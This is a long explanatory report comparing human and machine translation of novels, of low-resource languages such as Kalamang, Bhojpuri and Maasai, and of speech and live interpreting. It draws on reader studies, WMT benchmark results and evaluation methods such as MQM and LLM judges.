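A translated novel can have no identifiable mistakes and still be dull to read, so pass-or-fail checks like those in the Last Translation Benchmark may miss part of the human lead in fiction. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), avid readers compared human and machine translations of 15 recent novels without being told which was which. They preferred the human translation in about two thirds of short passages. However, they could not reliably identify the machine translation, and in one novel they clearly preferred the machine translation.

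### More than accuracy

Editors and readers expect a literary translator to get the meaning right and also to reproduce the author's voice, rhythm, wordplay and level of formality. The translation has to stay consistent over hundreds of pages, so that readers recognise a character's favourite expression from chapter 2 when it returns in chapter 20. These aims often conflict. For example, a pun may work in the new language only if the translator changes what it is about.

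Translators of fiction take liberties with the source. In *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) found that at least 55% of the paragraphs in their sample of published translations split or merged sentences from the original. Translators also change details on purpose. Karpinska and Iyyer ask whether it is really a mistake to translate "bonito" as "tuna" for English readers who may not know bonito.

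Even a very short line can require several decisions. The literary translator Daniel Hahn gives the example of "T'es fatigué, toi?", from a French text he was translating. Victoria Livingstone retells it in a piece quoted in *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025). The words mean "Are you tired?", but the masculine spelling "fatigué" also shows that the person addressed is male. "T'es" and "toi" are informal, and the characters had spoken more formally until then, so the line signals a change in their relationship.

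"Are you tired?" keeps the basic meaning but loses the gender, the new familiarity, the casual tone and the emphasis. Losing the gender may not matter if the reader already knows it. The familiarity is harder to replace because English uses "you" for strangers and lovers alike. "You tired?" is about as casual as the clipped "T'es", and "What about you, tired?" keeps some of the emphasis of the final "toi". The translator could also leave the question plain and have the speaker use a nickname for the first time in the next line. These options work only if the earlier dialogue is stiff enough for the reader to notice the change. An annotator who sees the line alone would probably accept all of them.

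### Literary paragraphs in 2022 and 2023

Before LLMs were in wide use, human translators had a large lead in fiction. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (Thai, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022) compared published English translations of older novels with the output of Google Translate. Three professional literary translators, working from German, French and Russian, each compared the two versions of 50 paragraphs with the source in view. Three English experts, such as creative writers and copy editors, compared all 150 pairs without the source. None of the judges knew that a machine had written one of the versions. The translators preferred the human version 84% of the time and the English experts 85%.

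The two groups agreed on the rate but sometimes had different reasons. In one case, all three English experts chose the human version because it flowed better, but the translator chose Google's because the human had left things out and turned a "European-educated chef" into a "trained European chef". Nearly half of the errors the translators identified were overly literal wording. The next most common errors, such as inconsistent pronouns, came from ignoring context.

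LLMs that could translate a whole paragraph at once avoided many of the context errors. Karpinska and Iyyer used GPT-3.5 to translate 180 paragraphs from recent novels across 18 language pairs. The judges, most of them hired translators, preferred the whole-paragraph translations to GPT-3.5's sentence-by-sentence versions 71.1% of the time, and to Google Translate's 82.8% of the time. They marked 2 inconsistencies in the whole-paragraph versions, compared with 25 in the sentence-by-sentence ones.

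The whole-paragraph versions still had 480 mistranslations, or about 2.7 per paragraph. Translations into English had 87, those into Polish 170 and those into Japanese 223. Each language had the same number of paragraphs, but different people marked the errors in each. The experiment included no human translations, so it measures progress between machines, not how far machines still trail human translators.

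### Why counting errors misses the difference

Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, tested whether the usual ways of judging translations can detect a human lead in fiction. They collected 188 paragraphs from classic and contemporary books, in four combinations of English, German and Chinese, and compared published human translations with the output of nine systems. The judges were four language students and four professional translators. The table shows how often each method put the human translation ahead of the top systems (GPT-4o, Google Translate, DeepL and, for Chinese, Qwen).

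| Judges | Method | Human translation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Students | MQM error marking | 42.7% |
| Students | Score from 0 to 6 | 42.5% |
| Students | Choosing the best and worst version | 82.1% |
| Professional translators | Score from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | MQM with a literary prompt | 9.6% |

The same students seemed to see no clear human lead when they marked errors, but a large one when they picked the version they thought best. Ties explain part of the difference. Two translations with no marked errors get the same MQM score, so the human version doesn't count as ahead, whereas picking a best version rules out ties. But the students clearly did prefer the human version, since picking at random from four or five versions would favour it only 20% to 25% of the time.

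MQM works well when the machine makes many errors. Against the weaker systems, the students' error marking put the human translation ahead 91.0% of the time. MQM works badly when the remaining difference is in style. In a passage from Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, one of the novels in the 2026 reader study, the machine wrote "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The human translator, Bill Johnson, wrote of legs that "won't do what they're told to" and of eyes too weak to see the world clearly. An MQM annotator might mark two minor errors in the machine's version, for a penalty of 2, while a single wrong date carries a penalty of 5. Many annotators would mark nothing, since the meaning is clear, even though a whole novel written this way would be tiring to read.

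Zhang and colleagues found that 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations had no marked errors but were still worse than the human ones in wording or style. Counting errors misses this difference. It also penalises professional translators, who told the researchers that they sometimes deliberately leave something out or shift the meaning to make the text more expressive.

The argument that choosing the best version is the better method is partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues assumed from the start that experienced human translators are better than machines and judged each method by how often its results matched that assumption. The professionals' scores are more convincing evidence of a real lead. Using the same scale as the students, the professionals rated the human translations 1.8 points above GPT-4o's, compared with the students' 0.4. But they covered only three of the four language pairs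 and worked for only six or ten hours each, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### Ordinary readers in 2026

Ferstler and colleagues used much stronger machine translations and judges who were more like a book's actual audience. The 15 judges said they read between 12 and 120 books a year, and they did not see the original text. The novels were originally in French, Polish or Japanese, and their English translations appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the models were less likely to have memorised them.

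Two LLMs produced the machine translations. Claude Opus 4.6 read the opening of each novel and wrote guidelines on matters such as register and terminology, and GPT-5.4 translated the novel in pieces. Both models reviewed each piece, one for accuracy and the other for voice and style, and sent weak ones back for revision. They then reviewed the assembled draft for quality and consistency, and revised it again if necessary.

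Each participant read about 8,000 words of a novel in one version, answered questions, and then did the same with the other version. At least a day later, they compared the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words. Two participants did this for each novel, reading the versions in opposite orders.

After reading the full excerpts, readers wanted to continue with the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which was not a significant difference. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 side-by-side passages, a significant difference. With only 30 comparisons, a simple test would detect a true preference of 68%, the rate in the side-by-side passages, slightly less than half the time, so the weaker result for full excerpts may reflect the small sample. Another possible explanation is that people notice awkward phrases when comparing passages but don't mind them much when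 absorbed in a story. After reading the machine version, 54% rated their desire to read on at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 66% for the human version.

The machine's main weakness was uneven quality. Readers highlighted wording they thought especially good or poor, and passages in which they marked at least 10% of the words as poor made up 41.7% of the machine's output but only 11.9% of the human translators'. They complained most often about sentence structure and having to stop and reread. They praised both versions for smoothness, but 12 of 30 comments on the human versions mentioned being drawn into the story, compared with 5 of 30 on the machine's.

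The results depended more on the book than on its original language. Readers preferred the machine translation in 4% to 88% of passages, depending on the book. The highest share was for *Hooked: A Novel of Obsession*, and both of its readers agreed. Published translations vary in quality too, although the ones used here were all of critically acclaimed fiction.

Readers also disagreed with each other. Each novel had two readers, who chose the same version of the full excerpt for only 6 of the 15 novels, slightly fewer than expected by chance. They agreed on 63.7% of the short passages, and on 79.5% of those where both saw a significant difference. There may be no single answer to which version of a novel is better overall, even if most people can agree that a particular sentence is clumsy.

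When asked which version was the machine's, readers were right in 17 of 30 comparisons. Some relied on popular beliefs, for example that AI uses a lot of dashes or avoids swearing. In 28 of the 30, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. They may have preferred a version because they believed a person had written it, or they may have assumed that the better version was human. If their guesses about who wrote each version influenced their preferences, this probably hid some of the human lead, because so many of the guesses were wrong.

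Unlike the readers, the automatic metrics MetricX, CometKiwi and LiTransProQA all rated the machine translation above the human one. LiTransProQA uses an LLM to answer questions about a literary translation. Its score for the machine translation was probably too high, because the translation process had used a modified version of LiTransProQA to review drafts.

A smaller trial suggests that the human lead is larger outside English. Ferstler and colleagues used the same process to translate one Japanese novel into Spanish, French and Polish, and one Polish novel into Japanese. Five native speakers preferred the published human translation in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five identified the machine translation. Where the Polish translator wrote "nekrolog" (obituary), the machine wrote a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". The trial covered only two books, and some of the readers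 were researchers or volunteers. However, Karpinska and Iyyer also found more errors in Polish and Japanese than in English.

### Comparing translators, students and readers

Professional translators have preferred human work most strongly, at 84% in 2022 and 94% in 2024. The avid readers' 68% in 2026 is lower, but they also read much better machine translations. Measuring how much of the drop is due to the change in judges would require professional translators to assess the 2026 passages as well.

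Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Literary translators and English experts had nearly the same preferences in 2022, when the faults of machine translation were obvious to anyone. Two years later, students using a 0-to-6 scale missed a difference that professionals saw clearly. As machine output improves, noticing its faults seems to take more expertise, or a method that makes people choose between translations. Readers without the original can't tell whether a pleasing sentence is faithful to it, though a publisher might reasonably care more about what readers think than what experts think.

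### The easy literary texts of WMT25

Kocmi and colleagues found that literary text was the easiest domain at WMT25 and speech the hardest. The choice of texts explains much of the literary result, which seems odd because translators consider literary writing so demanding.

The English source was the first two chapters of an amateur writer's story, posted in April 2025 on the fan fiction website Archive of Our Own. Its sentences average about 11 words, compared with 24 in the news texts, which were opinion pieces that the organisers chose for their more complex style. The organisers also had too little literary material to apply the difficulty sampling they used for news, social media and speech. The speech transcripts also contained recognition errors. The Japanese source, for translation into Chinese, was two short stories from 1938 and 1942 that the organisers chose partly for their accessible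 prose.

The 85 segments come from one story, so they can't represent fiction in general. Its author may write plain dialogue, while another writes in dialect or page-long sentences. The domains might have ranked differently in a contest built on *Needle's Eye*.

The scoring may also have made literary text look easier. Most WMT25 judges used ESA, whose overall score can reflect style. But when the students in Zhang and colleagues' study gave overall scores, they saw little difference between people and the best machines. Literary texts were "easiest" in the sense that their translations scored well, which doesn't mean that machines translated them better than people.

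### Whether a model can learn style

*Workflow matters*, an article in the journal *Target*, provides the best evidence that machines can match professionals on style. It compares professional translations with those of two systems, each made up of several LLM agents. One system drafts and revises as human translators do. The other divides the work into smaller steps, with separate agents for planning, style and coherence. Expert evaluators rated both about as accurate as the professionals and found the second system's style better and more poetic. In blind evaluations, judges often preferred the machine translations, particularly for fluency.

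However, the second system sometimes added material that was not in the original, and a judge may enjoy an image without realising that the author never wrote it. *Workflow matters* also notes that an earlier multi-agent system, TransAgents, left out substantial parts of longer texts. A translation can read very smoothly because it omits the awkward parts.

Using several agents does not guarantee a good result, since the system that lost to human translators in the 2026 reader study also planned, drafted and revised. To choose that system, Ferstler and colleagues had six people compare five set-ups on 16 other novels. The chosen system ranked first for five novels and a simpler one using Gemini 3.1 Pro for four, so the more elaborate process may have had no real advantage. Zhang and colleagues found no substantial improvement when they gave GPT-4o more complex prompts.

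Prompts can change a machine translation's style. Abstracts from the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026)* describe two experiments with newspaper editorials. Scourneau and De Faria Pires asked a model for more variety when translating 18 British editorials into French, and its vocabulary and sentence structures became more varied. Lai and Li translated Spanish editorials into Chinese and found that prompts drawing on translation theory reduced awkward phrasing, but unidiomatic phrasing persisted. These methods may not work as well on a novel, where the right style depends on who is speaking.

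Training is another option. At the same conference, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör described training a model with rewards for varied vocabulary as well as translation quality. Both improved on their automatic measures for literary translation from Turkish and German. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) reports that training with a separate reward model raised a literary quality score from 65.7 to 67.3 out of 100. All the judges were LLMs, so neither result shows that readers would notice the improvement.

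### Whether machine output flattens style

Livingstone argues that AI translation will flatten style and nuance. She recalls working on a Spanish version of an advertisement that compared water pollution to "rubber duckies". Her Mexican colleague found the literal translation bizarre because the toy does not have the same cultural associations in Mexico as in the United States, so they used a general word for toys instead. In 2025 ChatGPT gave her the literal translation. It had only a single sentence to translate, so the example shows only what it does by default, not what it could do with a proper brief.

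Measurements of whole collections give the argument some support. Zhang and colleagues found that human translations followed the source's sentence structure less closely than any system's translations did, and shared fewer words with the other versions. In another 2026 conference paper, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove compared four models' English-to-Dutch translations. The literary translations had a rich vocabulary, though the news and poetry did not. But the models' translations resembled one another more than human translations did, and the researchers could clearly tell the two groups apart. The problem for fiction may therefore be sameness more than a limited vocabulary, and readers might not object to that sameness in any single novel.

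Post-editing does not necessarily solve the problem. Dorst, Nas and Zeven found that people correcting machine translations of literary texts changed one in three metaphors. The post-editors thought the output was quite poor and said correcting it took more effort than translating from scratch would have. Some also found it hard to decide whether a machine's solution was acceptable, so flat phrases that aren't quite bad enough to replace may remain in the text.

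Automatic judges could make the flattening worse. Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas had experienced literary translators annotate human, machine and post-edited translations for creativity. Automatic scores correlated poorly with these annotations, especially for poetry. LLM judges favoured machine translations and penalised creative solutions. Training a model on such a judge's scores will reward it for avoiding those solutions. *Better Literary Translation* checked how well its four LLM judges agreed with one another, which cannot reveal a bias they all share.

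Flattening of this kind would come from the training method, and better rewards might reduce it. In *Beyond Reproduction*, Zhang, Eger and colleagues propose testing comprehension and creativity separately on excerpts from 11 books, which could help show whether a model misunderstood a passage or understood it and translated it blandly. Human readers could also supply the reward. Ferstler and colleagues collected about 7,200 phrases that readers had highlighted as good or poor. Where two versions of a passage differed in their highlights, the reader preferred the one with more good and less poor wording 91.5% of the time. A developer could train a model to predict those highlights and use it in place of an LLM judge, then repeat the blind test with new novels and new readers.

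## Languages with little written text

The novels in the reader studies came from languages with large publishing industries. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have few books, and many have almost no translated text. People seem to have their safest lead in these low-resource languages, because machine translation into them is often poor and sometimes unusable. There is little evidence for that lead, however, because few tests include a good human translation and qualified judges are hard to find.

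### Why quality falls and how developers compensate

A translation model learns a word from the contexts in which it occurs. A word that occurs once in every million words of a language will appear about 100 times in a training collection of 100 million words, which is enough to show its usual meanings and forms. It has only an 18% chance of appearing at all in a collection of 200,000 words. Most words in any language are rare, so a small collection misses much of the vocabulary. The problem is worse in languages with many word endings, because the collection may include a verb but not the form needed for a translation.

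The available text also covers a narrow range of subjects. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) points out that large multilingual collections contain too much formal and religious writing and too little dialect and everyday speech. A model that learned a language mainly from its Bible translation may be able to translate "shepherd" but not "password".

Developers partly make up for this with transfer. They train one network on many languages, and what it learns from a large language helps with smaller ones that share its words or grammar. In 2022 Meta's No Language Left Behind project (NLLB) combined this approach with a large data-collection effort to cover 200 languages. Earlier systems had tended to get worse as developers added languages, but NLLB largely avoided that. Its test set, FLORES-200, became the standard one for small languages. Volunteers and researchers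 are still improving its successor, FLORES+, and related collections. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data Initiative* (Dale, Burchell et al., 2025) reports eight accepted contributions, seven of which extended or revised existing datasets.

Transfer helps a model understand a small language much more than it helps the model write one. A Spanish speaker can work out much of a Portuguese newspaper but could not write an article for it. Similarly, a model translating into English can infer what an unfamiliar word means from its context or from related words, and it already writes English well. When translating into the small language, it has to produce the exact word with the right ending.

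When a model can't write in a language with little written text, it often writes in a larger neighbouring language instead. In their first selection of translations for WMT26, Kanojia and colleagues found Ukrainian or Russian in 63 of the 198 documents that should have been in Belarusian. Thirteen documents that should have been in Armenian were in Russian, although Armenian has its own alphabet and is only distantly related to Russian.

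Developers also use back-translation, as the CUBBITT team did for Czech, but it needs a fairly good model to start with. If the first model invents words or drops half the sentence, the next one is trained on those mistakes.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Another approach is to put reference works into an LLM's prompt. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. If a model could learn to translate from these, it would not need millions of translated sentences.

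*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2024) compared how well LLMs and a person could translate Kalamang using the same materials: a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Tanzer and colleagues chose Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers, because LLMs had seen practically none of it. The test had 50 short sentences in each direction. The person, who did not know Kalamang before studying the materials, scored 57.0 on chrF into Kalamang and 51.6 into English. The best LLM scores were 45.8 and 44.7.

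Google's Gemini team later gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the whole book and reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. This is a much weaker claim than human parity, because the learner was not fluent. A fluent speaker of Kalamang and English would presumably have done far better than either the learner or the model. As Aycock and colleagues note, the learner could also learn Kalamang from the test sentences during the test, and in the Gemini comparison the same person rated both the model's translations and their own. The experiment compares how much a person and a machine learn from the same materials, and on that measure the human lead shrank quickly.

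Aycock and colleagues then asked which parts of the book had helped. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations, gave each part to the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, and tested the model on all 100 sentences. They scored the results with chrF++, which counts matching words as well as characters, so these scores can't be compared with those above.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
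|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Example sentences, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book's text, but adding them to the examples did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples and word pairs, though glossed examples scored within 0.7 points of the whole book. The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to vocabulary. Across prompts, the score depended closely on how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt, and the explanations contain some Kalamang words that the examples lack.

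The results were similar for two larger languages in which the model already had some ability. For Nepali, adding a grammar book made almost no difference. For translation into Guarani, adding a whole grammar book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, while adding a few relevant example sentences raised it to 29.2.

A method that needs much less computing did nearly as well in one direction. A small NLLB model, trained for an hour on the Kalamang book's example sentences, scored 34.2 into Kalamang but only 28.6 into English. Adding 400 real sentence pairs raised those scores by 4.5 and 8.3 points respectively. One round of back-translation raised the score into English by 3 points but lowered the score into Kalamang by 2.2, probably because the starting model produced poor Kalamang.

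These results don't show that LLMs can't use grammar. When Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, it did best with the examples plus a standardised list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English. With only 100 test sentences, the study could also have missed a small benefit in translation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model even by 2024 standards, and a current model that works through a sentence rule by rule might make better use of the same book.

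### A system for 1,600 languages

In March 2026 Meta released Omnilingual MT, which covers far more languages than NLLB. Alastruey and colleagues combined public text, back-translation and new translations, including a training set that people translated into 108 very small languages. The system can look up relevant translated examples while it works. Its models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters and match or beat a general LLM with 70 billion, so specialised training helps a lot here.

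The system translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, but the standard for counting a language is low. Alastruey and colleagues call the performance "non-trivial", which is far below publishable quality. They also say the system comes close to solving understanding for all 1,600 languages, but their own count of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" rises from about 200 to just over 400.

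For most of these languages, the only text available for testing is the Bible. The Omnilingual MT team translated Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages and found that many other models' output did not resemble the target language at all. Omnilingual MT produced coherent text in many more of the languages. But the human Bible translation serves as the reference, so it gets no score. The test also can't show how the system would handle a clinic leaflet or a text message. The team's own benchmark, BOUQuET, has more varied text and covers 275 languages.

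### Human translators in smaller languages

WMT25 did include human translations in several smaller languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine in all five of these pairs.

| From English to | Human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Paid translators | 0.69 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators | 0.53 |
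| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 88.7 | 94.2 | Bilingual crowd workers | 0.57 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Bilingual crowd workers | 0.85 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Bilingual crowd workers | 0.17 |

Bhojpuri, spoken by tens of millions of people in India and Nepal, is the most surprising case. There is little Bhojpuri text for training, but the language is close to Hindi and uses the same script, so training on Hindi text helps with Bhojpuri too. Gemini scored significantly higher than the human translation, even though that translation was good. It also beat COILD-BHO, a small LLM adapted to Bhojpuri, by 26 points.

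The Maasai result provides almost no evidence about whether humans or machines translate better. Kocmi and colleagues report that neither the human translation nor any system reached 10 out of 100, and they describe the translations as largely unusable. Many systems wrote Swahili, which many Maasai people speak but which belongs to a different language family. That can't explain why a professional agency's translation scored 9.6. The translator may have done very poor work, or the judges may have expected another variety or spelling of the language. The judges may also have been rejecting whole passages at once, since they marked an average of only 1.4 errors per segment, compared with 3.7 in Bhojpuri, where scores were far higher. Gemini officially beat the human translation by a statistically significant 0.2 points, but that difference means very little without a second translation and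 new judges.

There is some reason to distrust the crowd workers' scores. The same company supplied the judges for Serbian, and a researcher with translation experience found that those judges had left nonexistent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. After re-marking 40 documents, she found that the original scores had perhaps been too harsh on the human translation, but that Gemini was still clearly better. No one has published a similar check for Bhojpuri.

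When experienced translators were the judges, people had a real lead over machines in Icelandic and Estonian. Icelandic has only a few hundred thousand speakers, but it also has trained translators and a national institute that studies the language. The size of the human lead therefore depends on how well a country trains its translators, as well as on how badly machines do. In a small language without a translation profession, both human and machine translations may be weak.

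WMT25 also allows a rare comparison of old and new systems by the same judges, because the organisers included an NLLB model. In Icelandic, NLLB scored 24.1, 63 points behind the human translation, while Gemini was 10 points behind. In Bhojpuri, NLLB was 17 points behind and Gemini was 2 points ahead. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because this was not the largest NLLB model and NLLB was built to translate single sentences, not the long paragraphs in this test. Even so, most of the gap between NLLB and the human translations closed in three years.

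### Tests without a human translator or a qualified judge

WMT26 added some much smaller languages, announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026). They include Ladin and Ligurian, both from Italy, and Northern Sámi, from the far north of Europe. Larger newcomers include Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh. Language institutes for Ladin and Ligurian are helping to sponsor the translations and judging, which should make it easier to find people who know the languages well. But WMT planned no human reference for many pairs and expected any other references to be post-edited or automatically selected machine output, so it never planned to test a person working alone in these languages.

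For Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh, Kanojia and colleagues could compare machines only with one another. Their own system, PseudoRef, trailed six leading systems by 1.2 points in Armenian, 3.1 in Kazakh and 9.0 in Belarusian. These figures are useful to developers, but they don't show how close the leading systems are to a competent Belarusian translator.

Developers of tools that evaluate translations automatically have the same difficulty. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes one such tool, which covers translations into Northern Sámi, among others, though none of its developers speaks the language. To test it, they took 2,000 Sámi segments, assumed half were correct, and damaged the others by deleting or inserting random words and changing punctuation. They admit that this is nowhere near equivalent to real data. A translation system is more likely to choose the wrong case ending than to insert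 a random word, and a tool tuned on random damage may miss that error.

Simple word-matching scores can also fail. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports human ratings of 50 machine translations into Wolof, a West African language. The ratings of meaning had a correlation of only 0.12 with METEOR, a metric that compares a translation's words with a reference. With 50 sentences, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.39, but even 0.39 is weak. Wolof allows several word orders, and speakers accept loans such as French "pied" for "feet", which METEOR counts as wrong if the reference has a Wolof word. Low automatic scores in a small language therefore don't always mean bad translations, and they can make a human lead look larger than it is.

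### Common and rare texts in the same language

A language can have plenty of text overall but very little on a particular subject. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, using two works by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. One explains his theory of the body and has two published English translations. The other is a collection of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English.

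Three LLMs from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each translated ten passages of about 215 words from each work. Specialists marked the errors without knowing which model had made them, and agreed on every mark. They used a version of MQM that starts at 100 and subtracts the penalty points per 100 words. A critical error carries 25 penalty points, so one critical error lowers a passage's score by nearly 12 points.

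Translations of the theoretical work averaged 95.2 and those of the drug recipes 79.9. Most of the difference came from two recipe passages full of rare terms. On one of them, Gemini scored 65.8, Claude 21.8 and GPT-5 zero. Without those two passages, the recipes averaged 91.4. Terminology accounted for about three quarters of the errors in the recipes, compared with 44% in the theoretical work. Passages with rarer terms scored lower (r = −0.97), though the two worst passages probably have a lot of influence on that correlation.

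The models may have memorized parts of the published translations of the theoretical work, since their output matched those translations more closely than it matched the specialists' own translation of the recipes. But they did nearly as well on ordinary passages that had never appeared in English, so memorization can't explain most of their success.

The study has no human score to compare with these. A specialist in ancient medicine would surely have done better on the worst passages, but a general classicist might also have struggled. Some of the words occur only once or a few times in surviving Greek, and scholars disagree about exactly which copper compound "chalkanthos" was. More training text can't settle such cases, because hardly any exists. A human translator can't settle them with certainty either, though a specialist is more likely to recognise the problem and add a note.

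### Whether more text or better learning would close the gap

More text clearly helps, since just 400 sentence pairs made a large difference in Kalamang. The obstacle is mostly the labor of producing it. One translator working at 2,000 words a day would need about 20 working years to translate 10 million words. A hundred translators could do it in under three months, which is feasible for a language like Bhojpuri or Maasai if someone pays for it. Kalamang speakers could not feasibly do the same because the work would take up much of the community's time.

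Models could translate languages like Kalamang better if they learned more from the materials that already exist. The human learner got more from the book than the first LLMs did, so it contained useful information that those models missed. Aycock and colleagues suggest that people learn this kind of task best from examples with explanations, while the LLMs they tested learned mainly from the examples. If newer models can use the explanations too, they could improve in thousands of languages without any new text. But a list of about 3,800 words won't include everything people talk about, which limits how much either a person or a machine can learn from these materials.

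Speakers of these languages know things that nobody has written down, such as current slang, local names for things, and which of two correct phrases sounds rude. In translation, this knowledge is the strongest reason to expect a lasting human lead, since better software alone can't supply the missing facts. But the lead belongs to fluent speakers, and an agency translator with only a partial command of the language may not have it. The lead would also shrink as linguists and speakers record more of the language.

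For languages with millions of speakers and a widely spoken related language, ordinary translators may already have lost their lead over machines, as they seem to have in Bhojpuri. For the smallest languages, the human lead will probably last much longer, but the existing tests are too weak to measure it. A better version of the Kalamang experiment would use a current model and new sentences, and would have fluent speakers translate the sentences and judge the results.

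## Spoken language and live interpreting

Speech is difficult for machines even in languages with plenty of text. Speakers hesitate, restart sentences and interrupt one another, and a live interpreter has almost no time to revise. In the most detailed recent comparison, the best machine made fewer errors than most of the human interpreters on a prepared speech, but more than most on an interview.

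### Two designs and their errors

A cascade system translates speech in separate steps. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a translation model translates the text and, if listeners want audio, a speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud. Each step receives only the output of the one before, so the translation model can't use the original audio to resolve a doubtful word.

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) gives examples from a test of five commercial systems translating English speech into Chinese. When a speaker said "raw computing power", one system transcribed "raw" as "rule" and another as "real", and each translated the wrong word. A transcript can also miss a change of speaker. In an interview, one person said "thank you for having me" and the other replied "Not at all". One system ran the two remarks together and translated them as thanks for not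 having to attend in person.

In an end-to-end system, a single model takes in sound and produces the translation. ByteDance Seed's *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (2025) describes one such system for Chinese and English. An audio encoder turns sound into a form that an LLM can process, and the LLM can produce text, or speech that imitates the speaker's voice. Because the model has access to the sound while it translates, a change of voice can affect the result. The model can still confuse similar words or leave something out, and without an intermediate transcript, it is harder to find where the mistake arose.

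ByteDance's system scored well above four commercial products, but the systems differ in much more than their design, so the result doesn't show that a single model is better than a chain of models. It isn't always clear which design a product uses, because an end-to-end system can also display a transcript, as Ding points out.

### Recorded speech at WMT

WMT's speech tests use recordings, so nobody has to keep up with the speaker. For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos and transcribed them automatically. Difficulty sampling removed 90% of the clips, and a manual check removed about two thirds of the rest. Participants received the recordings and transcripts, and judges compared the translations with the video.

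Speech received the lowest scores of any kind of text, probably because of errors in the transcripts. In 11 of the language pairs from English (excluding Maasai, where all scores were very low), the best speech score averaged 82.8, compared with 87.5 for news. Length may explain part of the difference. The English speech segments averaged 145 words and the news segments 95, so each speech segment had more chances for a mistake that lowered its score.

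The speech was hard for the human translators too. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged higher than they did on it in 12 of 15 language pairs, including Estonian and Japanese, where the human translation won overall. Many of these differences were small. The largest was in Russian, where the human translation scored 49.5 on speech and Gemini 74.8. The human translation into Russian scored 91.5 on fiction, so the problem was probably specific to the speech.

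The translators may have worked from faulty transcripts. Kocmi and colleagues mention correcting the transcripts against the video only for the translations from Czech. But Gemini also scored higher in both Czech pairs, by 1.4 points into Ukrainian and 5.7 into German, so bad transcripts can't be the whole explanation.

People's large apparent lead on speech at WMT26 was measured against PseudoRef, a poor stand-in for the best machines. Kanojia and colleagues report that the from-scratch and post-edited translations each averaged 83.4 on the spoken clips they shared with PseudoRef, 14.3 and 19.5 points ahead of it respectively. For 931 of its 1,515 spoken clips, PseudoRef used a translation by one of the smaller open models, and these averaged only 52.5. Its translations from GPT-5.5 or Gemini averaged 80.1.

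PseudoRef also had less information than the judges. Its models worked from a transcript, sometimes with a written description of the video, but never from the video itself. Kocmi and colleagues describe the WMT26 speech set as a test of multimodal ability, meaning the use of sound and pictures as well as text.

Comparisons with PseudoRef imply average speech scores of about 79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 76 to 78 for the other five leading systems. Subtracting these from the human score of 83.4 would put people roughly five to seven points ahead, but that score comes from different clips and fewer languages.

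The human lead over the best system is smaller when both are compared with PseudoRef. PseudoRef was about 15.5 points behind Gemini on speech, 14.3 behind translation from scratch and 19.5 behind post-editing. By this method, Gemini was about one point better than the from-scratch translators and four points worse than the post-editors. The evidence fits anything from a tie to a modest human lead, and none of it comes from live interpreting.

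### Latency

A simultaneous interpreter translates while the speaker is still talking. The delay between the original words and their translation is called latency. If the speaker talks at 140 words a minute, an interpreter with a latency of three seconds is about seven words behind.

Waiting helps because later words often settle the meaning of earlier ones. In the invented German sentence "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern nach langem Zögern abgelehnt" (Yesterday, after long hesitation, I rejected the contract), the main verb comes last. A system that has to produce an English verb after "Vertrag" must guess whether the speaker signed the contract, rejected it or lost it. If it waits for the verb, it will translate the sentence correctly but start the next one late. A human interpreter can gain time with a neutral opening such as "As for the contract".

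Some systems follow a fixed rule, such as waiting for three words and then producing one word for each new word they receive. Adaptive systems use the content to decide when to start. ByteDance's system receives sound in short pieces and, after each one, either stays silent or produces more of the translation. Its training rewarded accuracy, speaking and staying silent at the same points as a reference translation, and taking no longer to speak than the reference.

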